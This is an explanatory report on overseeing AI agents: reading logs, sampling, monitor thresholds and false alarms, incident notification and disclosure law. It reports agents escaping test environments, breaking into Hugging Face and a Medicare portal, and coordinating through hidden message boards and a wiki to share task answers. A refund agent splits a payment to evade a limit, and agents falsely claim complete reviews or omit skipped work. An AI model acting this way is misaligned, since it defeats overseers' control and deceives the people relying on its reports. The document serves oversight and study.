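The obvious problem with reading logs is their volume. Kapoor and colleagues collected more than 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, or about 115,000 tokens a run. Each run is roughly 85,000 words, the length of a novel, although much of it is probably earlier text that the harness resends with each call. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that paying a leading model to read very long logs several times can cost too much, and that an evaluator with a fixed budget might do better to run more tests. But they argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than additional runs. That seems plausible for a test that nobody has examined before, but they don't measure it.

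Storage is a weaker objection, at least for text. If a refund log takes 50 kilobytes, the month's logs take 2.5 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Logs are much larger for an agent that works from screenshots. A hundred screenshots at 200 kilobytes each take 20 megabytes a run, or a terabyte a month for the same number of runs.

Privacy is a more serious problem, since the logs contain customers' personal details. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists removing personal data among the steps to take before any analysis. But removing it can destroy evidence. If an agent sends one customer's money to another, a log with both names blanked out looks normal. The shop can avoid this by replacing each name with a code that stays the same throughout the log.

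Trade secrets limit what outsiders can check. METR was given access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning for its test of the model, on the condition that OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve the post before publication. METR understood this review to be about confidentiality and says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Newsroom America reports that a later METR study, on how far AI has accelerated Anthropic's own progress, was heavily redacted. Kirgis and colleagues propose that developers anonymise logs and give independent evaluators controlled access to them. The evaluators could then check the logs, but the public would still have to trust the evaluators' conclusions.

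Finally, an overseer is unlikely to read her 280th clean log of the week as carefully as the first, so a plan that depends on her reading thousands will fail even if the shop can afford her time.

### Breakdowns, links and samples

The shop can report something between one number and 50,000 logs. The easiest improvement is to break the success rate down by type of refund and to calculate the overall rate with the same mix of types every month. The rate for each type will be less precise because it is based on fewer refunds. If the shop divides its monthly sample of 400 into eight types with 50 refunds each, the margin of error on an 88 percent success rate grows from 3 percentage points to 9. The shop can reduce the margin by drawing a larger sample or using fewer types.

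Linking each figure to its runs also takes little work. In the June sample, agents reported 17 refunds as complete when no money had moved. The overseer should be able to click on that number and open the 17 logs to see whether the failures have one cause or several. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that the log also include the grader's input, the rule it applied and its decision, which lets the shop rescore old runs. If the shop decides in September that a refund without a confirmation email is not a success, it can recalculate the June figures by the same rule, so that the change doesn't look like a sudden drop in performance.

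The shop still has to decide which of the remaining logs to read. Dubois and colleagues, from METR, the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and elsewhere, describe random samples and several kinds of targeted ones. A reader can pick runs with tool errors, runs that came close to a step limit, tasks on which repeated attempts gave different results, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may indicate a shortcut. They also advise taking extra runs from rare but important categories. To cover more logs, a reader can look at only the beginning and end of some.

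In the refund shop, a targeted list might include payments just under $100, orders with more than one payment, and tickets that an agent marked "resolved" after a tool error. It would include the coffee-grinder run and the $240 refund that the agent split into three payments.

Random and targeted samples measure different things, and the shop has to report them separately. Suppose that in July its rules flag 1,000 of the 50,000 runs. The overseer reads 200 randomly chosen flagged runs and finds 40 wrongful refunds. She also reads 300 randomly chosen runs from the 49,000 that no rule flagged, and finds 3. If she combines the samples, the rate she gets depends on how many runs she read from each group. Here it is 43 in 500, or 8.6 percent, which would mean 4,300 wrongful refunds that month. If she had read 400 flagged runs instead of 200 and found wrongful refunds at the same rate, it would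 have been 11.9 percent, though the agents had done nothing differently.

A correct estimate gives each group its true size:

1,000 × 40/200 + 49,000 × 3/300 = 200 + 490 = 690 wrongful refunds, or 1.4 percent of runs.

This works only because she chose at random within each group. If she had picked the 200 flagged runs that looked worst, she could not have inferred anything about the other 800. The estimate of 490 is also very uncertain because it rests on three cases. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 100 to 1,400. Even so, it suggests that the rules may miss more wrongful refunds than they catch, which she could not have learned from the flagged runs alone. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading unflagged runs for this reason.

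The standard of accuracy differs as well. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a search for rare incidents can tolerate false alarms, because a person can dismiss them, so the main thing is to miss as little as possible. An estimate of a rate is biased by errors in either direction. In the July report, the two samples would therefore take two lines:

| Item | Result | How the shop chose the runs | Decision |
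|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refunds, flagged runs | 40 of 200 (20%; 15–26%) | Random draw from the 1,000 that the rules flagged | Try to recover the money; read the other 800 |
| Wrongful refunds, unflagged runs | 3 of 300 (1%; 0.2–2.9%) | Random draw from the other 49,000 | Write a rule that would have flagged these three; read 300 more |

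## Who should be told what, and how soon?

The overseer reads July's report in August, when most of the estimated 690 wrongful refunds are weeks old. She can try to recover the money and write a better rule, but even an accurate report comes too late for her to stop the payments.

A report is timely if it arrives while its recipient can still change the outcome, so the deadline depends on what the recipient can do. An on-call engineer can pause the agents immediately, so she needs to hear about a problem immediately, even at three in the morning. The board of directors decides whether the shop should use refund agents at all, so its report can wait until next month.

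### Seven recipients

Each group below could use a report on the shop's agents to make a different decision. The delay for the regulator comes from legislation, and the other delays are judgements about this shop.

| Recipient | Decision they can take | Form of report | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user who gave the task (here, the customer who wants a refund) | Accept the result, dispute it or ask for a person | A message or an entry on her order page that states what the agent did and what failed | Minutes |
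| The operating team | Cancel a payment, correct a case, withdraw a permission | Alerts on single runs; daily figures with links to the logs | Under an hour while the team can still cancel the payment; otherwise a day |
| Security staff on call | Pause the agents, cut off their access | A phone alert that names the run, the suspected harm and the way to stop it | Minutes, at any hour |
| Senior management and the board | Approve a restart, change the agents' limits, end their use | A short account of each serious incident; the monthly report | The same day for a serious incident; otherwise a month or a quarter |
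| The regulator | Investigate, order changes, warn other firms | A formal incident report, which the shop can supplement later | One to 15 days, depending on the law and the harm |
| Affected third parties | Change passwords, check their own systems, recover losses | A direct notice with times, the accounts involved and a contact | Hours after the shop identifies them |
| The public | Decide whether to use the service, look for the same fault elsewhere, press for rules | A published account, with corrections as the facts change | Days, or longer if publishing at once would help attackers |

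The customer needs an accurate report because she acts on what she is told. If her order page shows the refund, she has no reason to write again and trigger a second payment.

Affected third parties are people or firms outside the transaction, such as a stranger whose card the agent charged by mistake. They often need to know before the regulator does, because nobody else can change their passwords or check their accounts. They are easy to forget, since they have no contract with the shop and may never have heard of it.

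### The hour before a payment leaves

After June's problems, the shop began to hold each payment for an hour so that staff could cancel it. An alert about a payment is timely if, within that hour, the monitor reads the run, the alert reaches someone, and that person decides and presses "cancel". If the shop runs its monitor once a night, most alerts will be late even if all are correct.

How soon someone sees an alert depends on staffing as much as software. Suppose the agents pay refunds evenly around the clock, but staff read alerts for only 160 of the 720 hours in a month. About 78 percent of the refunds then go out when nobody is reading alerts. The shop could pay for night cover, or it could hold each payment the monitor flags until someone has read the alert. Holding payments is cheaper, but it delays honest customers whenever the monitor flags their refunds by mistake.

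### 1,044 alerts a month

Suppose that 50 of the month's 50,000 runs do serious harm. In one, the agent sends a customer's details to a stranger, and in another it pays the same person again and again. The monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest:

0.90 × 50 = 45 true alerts

0.02 × 49,950 = 999 false alerts

Of the 1,044 alerts, 4.3 percent are true, so the overseer dismisses 22 false alerts for every true one. Reviewing them all at five minutes each takes 87 hours, more than half of her working month.

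This isn't a bad monitor, since it is right about 98 percent of the harmless runs. But harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces far more alerts than the harmful runs do. Let p be the share of runs that are harmful, r the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are true is

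rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

With a perfect catch rate (r = 1), the share of alerts that are true would rise only from 4.3 to 4.8 percent. To make half of the alerts true, the shop would have to cut f from 2 percent to 0.09 percent, which means 45 false alerts instead of 999. A vendor that quotes only its monitor's catch rate has left out f, which matters more here.

### Thresholds and tired readers

Many monitors score each run, and the operator chooses how high a score must be to raise an alert. The table compares three thresholds using invented figures.

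| Threshold | Harmful runs flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Reading time | Harmful runs that staff recognise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 of 50 | 999 | 4.3% | 87 hours | 27 (60% of those flagged) |
| Middle | 40 of 50 | 250 | 14% | 24 hours | 36 (90%) |
| High | 30 of 50 | 50 | 38% | 7 hours | 27 (90%) |

If staff recognised every harmful run they read, the shop could choose a threshold by comparing the cost of their time with the cost of the harm. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one would find five more harmful runs but take 63 more hours of reading, or about 12 and a half hours per run. The extra reading is worthwhile if each harmful run costs the shop thousands of dollars, but probably not if it costs $50.

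The last column allows for fatigue, since someone who has just dismissed 22 false alerts may well read the next one less carefully. If staff recognise only 60 percent of the harmful runs at the low threshold, the shop spends 87 hours reading alerts and finds no more harmful runs than it would in 7 hours at the high threshold. The shop can measure how often its staff recognise harmful runs by planting known ones among the alerts, as it did in June with the managers' approvals.

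Using the same threshold for every kind of harm doesn't make much sense, because a score for how likely a harm is doesn't measure how bad it would be. The shop can set severity levels, each with its own threshold and recipient. A suspected leak of customer data pages the person on call, even if the evidence is fairly weak. A suspected wrong payment goes into a queue that the operating team clears within the hour, and a badly worded email goes on a weekly list.

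Suppose 10 of the 50 harmful runs are data leaks, and a monitor built only for leaks catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other runs. It will page someone 59 times a month, about twice a day, and 9 of those pages will be for real leaks. A rota of several people could probably handle that many, but not 1,044 pages a month.

### A break-in that people saw coming

Someone can also receive a correct alert in time and still let the harm happen. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, agents built on OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

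OpenAI described the events in a post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* covers what the victim knew. Together they give this sequence:

| Date | Who learned what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Testing and training continued |
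| 27 June | After an alert, on-call staff traced suspicious activity to agents using the message board during a hacking test | They advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They repaired it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI knew of the break-in | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose | It published a notice, having reported the attack to law enforcement |
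| 17 July | OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's incident | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert showed unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigated and began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies found matching stolen credentials | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

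The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the staff who answered it worked out what the agents were doing, so a more sensitive monitor would have added nothing at that point. The staff seem to have lacked a clear rule about which behaviour requires a stop. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that new kinds of agent behaviour don't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Staff can also easily excuse activity that looks like hacking when the agents are being tested on hacking.

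The problem on 5 July was that the leaders of the response, who had the authority to keep the tests switched off, didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant that agents were exchanging information. Another team had seen the board almost six weeks earlier. The responders treated the episode as a compromised server, so they repaired the server, and by 8 July the agents had built a new message board. If the responders had known that the agents were teaching one another, they might have asked what the agents had already learned.

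IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) relies on OpenAI's own account of the case. The term "incident response failure" fits the events of June and early July, though OpenAI also admits that the monitors it uses on much of its other work were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

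That claim calls for some caution because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so it was testing them on a case whose answer it knew. Staff had also received an alert two weeks ahead, and it changed nothing. A page one day ahead would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the tests.

OpenAI now also requires staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff would have had to pause the June test, which carried on because nobody saw sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI is also writing down which behaviours require escalation, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

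A rule like this needs a monitor with few false alarms. The refund shop could apply it to 59 pages a month. With 1,044 alerts, either the shop would pause its agents constantly or its staff would learn to declare alerts false to keep refunds moving.

Thirty minutes may also be too long. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a government workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. OpenAI says it is working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

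OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and told the public the next day. The public learned ten days after the first break-in and eight weeks after the first internal sign in late May. The "time to disclosure" could accurately be reported as one day, ten days or eight weeks, so a firm that reports this figure should also state which event it counted from.

### The portal and the wiki

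Notification took much longer in Australia. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance. OpenAI knew by August and told the Australian government on 10 September. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* puts the gap between breach and notice at 84 days, which dates the breach to about 18 June.

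Those 84 days contain two delays with different remedies. OpenAI took at least six weeks to discover the access, and better monitoring might have shortened that. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. Meanwhile, OpenAI had not warned Services Australia to check its systems or preserve its own records.

Other developers have been slow too. According to TechRadar, Anthropic said that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. The article is an opinion piece by a co-founder of a security company, which benefits if firms worry about such delays, but Anthropic disclosed its figure against its own interest.

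OpenAI knew that its agents had been posting on a dormant German wiki for software developers and decided not to publish what had happened. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts that the agents wrote there, partly to pass one another answers to their tasks. The first successful post was on 24 May. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and began to delete the posts, and the agents put up backup pages. Someone on OpenAI's network visited the site on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day.

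Outside researchers published the story on 4 September, 75 days after that visit. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described in research publications. The company had historically treated misalignment (behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals or rules) as a research question.

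OpenAI's classification of each case determined who was told and how soon. It treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident, so it assigned a response team, notified the victim, and disclosed the incident within a day of making the connection. It treated the wiki case as research, where findings are held until the next paper or model release, even though a moderator was deleting thousands of posts.

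Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises comments to the US government in which Anthropic and Microsoft both said that existing definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Those definitions assume an intruder, so an agent that misuses access its operator gave it may never trigger the incident procedure.

### The rules that OpenAI promised

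After the wiki story, OpenAI said that within weeks it would publish rules for disclosing such behaviour. It published them eleven days later, on 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework is voluntary. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate and publish it.

Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs little further work, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, such as those that may require notice to third parties, have no fixed timetable.

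According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI says that the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the track for complex cases. The worst incident so far would therefore have had no publication deadline, although OpenAI did disclose it quickly. Complex investigations are hard to schedule, but OpenAI could still promise a short statement of what it knows within a fixed number of days and leave the date of the full account open.

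OpenAI published six reports with the framework. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* says that a report covers what happened, any harm, and how the company discovered the behaviour. One case dates from October 2025, eleven months before the public heard about it. OpenAI describes its earlier disclosures as ad hoc and warns that six cases don't show how often such behaviour occurs. Readers would need a denominator to calculate a rate, and the case reports don't give one.

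### Legal deadlines

Three laws set deadlines for telling a government about AI incidents:

| Law | Who has to report | Deadline | Recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants | 15 days after learning of a serious incident; 10 days if someone has died; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
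| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest ("frontier") models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours after learning of a safety incident | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

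The EU dates are later than those first set in the Act because a 2026 amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems, on which Article 73 depends. Article 73 also requires a provider to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, without waiting for the outer limit. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, so it can't use the usual excuse that it doesn't have all the facts yet.

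All three deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, so a company that detects problems slowly can report an incident later and still be on time. These laws may not have covered the Medicare case, but its dates show how much the length of the deadline matters. If OpenAI found out at any time in August, the 10 September notice would have missed a 72-hour deadline. It would have met a 15-day deadline if OpenAI found out on or after 26 August.

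The definitions also leave a lot out. SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force when the agents broke into Hugging Face. It defines critical safety incidents as those involving death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the break-in, so a duty to report would have depended on whether the agents' behaviour met the test for deception, which lawyers could argue either way.

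The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's reporting rules may not apply to the model that did most of the work in the breach. Article 73 covers systems on the EU market, and OpenAI used this model only for internal research.

The refund shop probably has no duties under any of the three, because it doesn't develop frontier models and refund agents are unlikely to count as high-risk. Older laws may still apply. For example, if an agent leaks the personal data of customers in the EU, the shop has 72 hours under the General Data Protection Regulation to tell the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

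Even 72 hours is a long time to wait for a report about an agent. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, so a regulator told on the third day would have learned of it as it was ending. A regulator can use a report that late to investigate or to warn other firms, but stopping the agents is up to whoever is on call.

### The practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act against their operators' rules. The agencies are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but firms that deploy such agents can also use the practices. The document uses the US administration's term "super intelligence", or SI, where most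 people would write AI.

They also supply the definition that Anthropic and Microsoft had found missing. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an "SI control incident" occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near miss stops short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Unauthorised financial transactions are one example of an incident, so the agent's splitting of a $240 refund into three payments to stay under the limit could qualify if the shop considered the breach significant.

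Suppose instead that a customer hides an instruction in her message, and the agent obeys it and pays her $5,000. This is not a control incident, because the definition counts an attacker-induced action as an instructed one. The distinction helps researchers who want to know why an agent misbehaved. But the shop has lost the money either way and needs to stop the next payment, so it should send both kinds of case to the same person on call.

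Under the voluntary incident practices issued by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, an operator should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including those compromised only as a route to the final target. It should share timelines and transcripts with those parties' own responders. After meeting its legal duties, it should also voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should inform the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", which gives a reluctant company room to delay.

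The request for near misses goes beyond what most incident laws require. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates formal notices to an authority from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Near misses belong mostly in the exchange. Sharing them lets other companies fix the same weakness before anyone is harmed, and companies will probably share more of them if a report doesn't read as an admission of fault.

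TechRadar complains that the practices address the wrong audience. By its count, four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. None of those parties was training or testing an advanced agent at the time. The criticism is partly unfair, because the practices do tell operators to notify the parties they affect. But an agency like Services Australia also needs to know how to spot someone else's agent in its own systems, because the notice may come 84 days late.

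Lawyers may slow the notices further. In the National Law Review's article, a law firm expects courts and insurers to treat the practices, though voluntary, as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. The firm also advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to keep the findings legally privileged. A company that follows this advice has a reason to hold back the timelines and transcripts that it should share under the practices. It can reduce the conflict by deciding in advance which facts it will release at once, such as the times, accounts and addresses involved.

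Most operators buy their models from a supplier, so reports also need to pass between the two. If the supplier discovers that a new version of its model sometimes skips identity checks, the shop needs to know that day, but none of the three AI laws entitles it to a notice. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop called for stronger contract terms on incident notices between suppliers and customers. The shop could ask for a named contact and a deadline in hours for such notices, and agree to the same terms for problems its own staff notice first.

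The agencies also recommend a channel for reports from outsiders, which people like the wiki's moderator or the coffee-grinder customer could use. At the shop, a complaint about a refund currently goes into the same inbox as every other message, and an agent answers it. The shop could instead send any message about an earlier refund to a staff member.

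## How accurate are the reports that agents write about their own work?

The customer, the board and the regulator may all act on an account that began as an agent's final message. In 2026, researchers compared thousands of these messages with the logs of the same runs and found that agents leave out most of what they did and often say they finished work when they didn't.

A final message can mislead its reader in several ways. In the coffee-grinder run, where the agent paid the customer $64 but the email tool timed out, they would look like this:

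| Problem | What the agent might write | Why it is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "$64 refunded" | The message leaves out the failed email |
| Unsupported claim | "The money will arrive tomorrow" | The log contains a payment reference but no arrival date, so the claim may or may not be true |
| Overclaim | "Confirmation sent" | The log records a time-out |
| Intentional lie | "Confirmation sent" | The agent had registered the time-out and wrote this so that the overseer would believe otherwise |

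An overclaim and a lie can use the same words. A log can show that a statement is false, but it rarely shows what the agent was trying to do.

### Reviews with unread files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* measures the accuracy of these reports most directly. In its benchmark, OverclaimBench, an agent is asked to review a folder of 100 to 519 files and write a one-page brief. The five tasks are a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release payments software, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan for a software team. The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, leaving 1,140 runs.

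The agents could have finished the work. Even the largest set of files fit within the amount of text that each of the eight proprietary models could process at once. The instructions also asked each agent to explain what its review had covered, so an agent that skipped files had an obvious place to say so.

The researchers measured what an agent had read by searching the results of its tool calls for lines that appear in only one file. A file counted as "touched" if at least one such line appeared, but a file name alone was not enough. This standard is generous, since 17.8 percent of the runs that touched every file had read less than half of the lines.

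Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of runs. An AI judge compared the agent's brief and final message with the list of unread files, and found that the agent misled its reader in 80.4 percent of these incomplete runs. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8 percent of them and did not mention the unread files in 27.5 percent. The researchers repeated each judgment eight times, and all eight agreed for 91 percent of the runs. The judge is therefore consistent, though it could still be making the same mistake each time.

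In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full after opening only one. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. In other runs, agents reported such gaps clearly. Claude Opus 5 wrote in one brief that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and called the unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

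The models differed in how much they read and in how they misled:

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap | Incomplete runs: kept silent | Incomplete runs: claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 of 100 | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 of 100 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 of 100 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 40 | 15.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
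| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 of 100 | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| All twelve models | 366 of 1,140 | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports, at 59 percent of its incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6-luna had the highest, at 96 percent. Grok-4.6 made by far the fewest false claims, but mainly because its reports did not mention the files it had skipped. It would have looked like the most honest model in the test if the researchers had counted only false statements.

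An overseer who sees a claim of a complete review doesn't know whether that run was complete, so she needs to know how often such claims are true. Agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs and touched every file in 366. Even if they claimed a complete review in all 366, only 47 percent of the claims would have been true.

### Missed defects and subagents

The researchers had planted one to four defects in each set of files, such as a fraud alarm that triggered no response. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that touched every file.

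Agents miss defects mostly because they haven't read the relevant lines, not because they overclaim. They reported the defect 83.2 percent of the time when those lines had reached them, and only 1.8 percent of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed an even larger share of defects, 76.8 percent, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the errors were hard to spot. The mix of tasks may also explain some of the 1.8-fold difference. An overclaim removes the warning that would let a reader act, for example by having someone check the 166 proofs that an agent skipped.

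Even when an agent truthfully reports that it reviewed everything, the report is limited evidence that it found all the defects, because agents that touched every file still missed about a third of them.

One way to get more files read is to have the agent split the work among other agents, called subagents. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran six Claude and GPT models 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the other half.

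| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that left a file unread | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of those incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all 600 runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

When the models used subagents, they left far fewer gaps but were less likely to admit the ones they left. An operator that required subagents would therefore receive fewer misleading reports overall and also learn about more of the defects.

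The 80 percent figure applies to long, tedious reviews. The researchers chose large and complicated sets of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. The experiment is no reason to expect an agent to misreport 80 percent of refunds, which take only five steps each.

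### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the agent's plan, log and final message in 5,851 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to record.

Their measure of omission is the share of logged actions that the final message doesn't mention:

omission = 1 − (logged actions mentioned in the message / all logged actions).

It averaged 0.906 over 5,115 sessions, so the final message mentioned 9.4 percent of the actions, or about one in eleven. (A model that matched some of the claims to actions was too generous to the agents, so the true share may be lower.)

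High omission isn't a fault in itself. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical message made four claims. A message that covered all 59 actions would be as long as the log, and nobody would read it. The measure also counts all actions equally, though some matter more to the overseer than others. The refund agent's overseer needs to know about the failed email but doesn't need to know that the agent looked up the order.

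Recoverability measures how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the message alone. Another model reads the message and lists the types of action it implies, such as reading a file or running a command. The researchers score this list against the log with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that appear in the log with the share of logged actions that appear in the list. The average score was 0.202, where 1 is a perfect match.

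That score also mostly reflects length. Suppose the log has 59 actions and the reader lists six, all of them correct. F1 is then 2 × 6 / (59 + 6), or 0.18. A low score therefore means that the message is a poor substitute for the log, though everything in it may be true.

Omissions in an agent's message are also only a weak sign that developers will later change or remove its code. The omission rate was just 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where they did so than in other sessions.

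### Drifting back to the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured whether the final message resembles what the agent planned more than what it did. For any two lists of steps, they find the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order. The repair index is

(steps the message shares with the plan − steps it shares with the log) / steps in the message.

Suppose a refund agent plans to look up the order, check the customer's identity, refund her and email her. It skips the identity check but reports all four steps in its final message. The message shares four steps with the plan and three with the log, so the index is (4 − 3) / 4, or 0.25. A positive value means the message is closer to the plan than to the log.

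The median index over 2,327 sessions was zero, so messages didn't generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55, and in the sessions with the greatest departures the messages did tend to resemble the plan more.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that training may favour coherent stories, or that agents may use the plan as an outline for the summary. They say their data can't settle the question. If the agent in the shop used its plan as an outline, it would need to change little more than the tense to turn "I'll check her identity" into "identity checked".

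Some of the drift probably comes from the way the study measures it. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, any steps that the message shares with the plan are also in the log. The index can therefore be positive only when the agent departs from the plan, which by itself creates part of the correlation.

The way the researchers classified steps may add to this. They sorted steps into six broad types, based on wording in plans and messages but on tool names and commands in logs. In one example, an agent's command-line text searches count as running commands rather than as reading. An agent that planned such a search, ran it and reported it accurately could therefore appear to have dropped its plan and then covered this up. Researchers could test how much of the drift is real by repeating the analysis with finer categories.

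### False claims in ordinary coding work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines how many reports contain something untrue. The researchers drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat and kept 435 usable reports, one per session. One author compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another checked the labels.

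A claim was "unfaithful" if the records contradicted it or did not fully support it. Of the reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. Most individual claims were sound, however. The accuracy figures that Yang and colleagues give for their automated detector imply that about one in five claims (484 of 2,356) were unfaithful.

The 37 percent figure describes the sample and may not hold for all coding work, since the developers in SWE-chat are early adopters who chose to share their sessions. The true share in the sample may be higher, because some claims could not be checked against the surviving records.

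For a closer look at what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues turned to a different set of 339 claims. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted these claims into four categories:

| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example from the study | A similar error in the refund shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent said that its fix ensured the database tables would exist, but the new code discarded every command | "Refund complete", when the payment still needs a manager's approval |
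| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent said that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, but it had 10 | "No earlier refunds", when the lookup returned two |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent said that a tool prints no completion message in its trial mode, and the user produced a trial run with the message | "The bank blocks refunds after 30 days", when it doesn't |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent said that the new version of a service was running and healthy, but the health check was for the old version | A payment reference from the customer's previous refund |

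The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some claims belong to several categories.

The table covers only errors that users caught, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims than it does here. A developer who restarts a server and sees the same error will probably complain, while one whose to-do list is miscounted may never notice.

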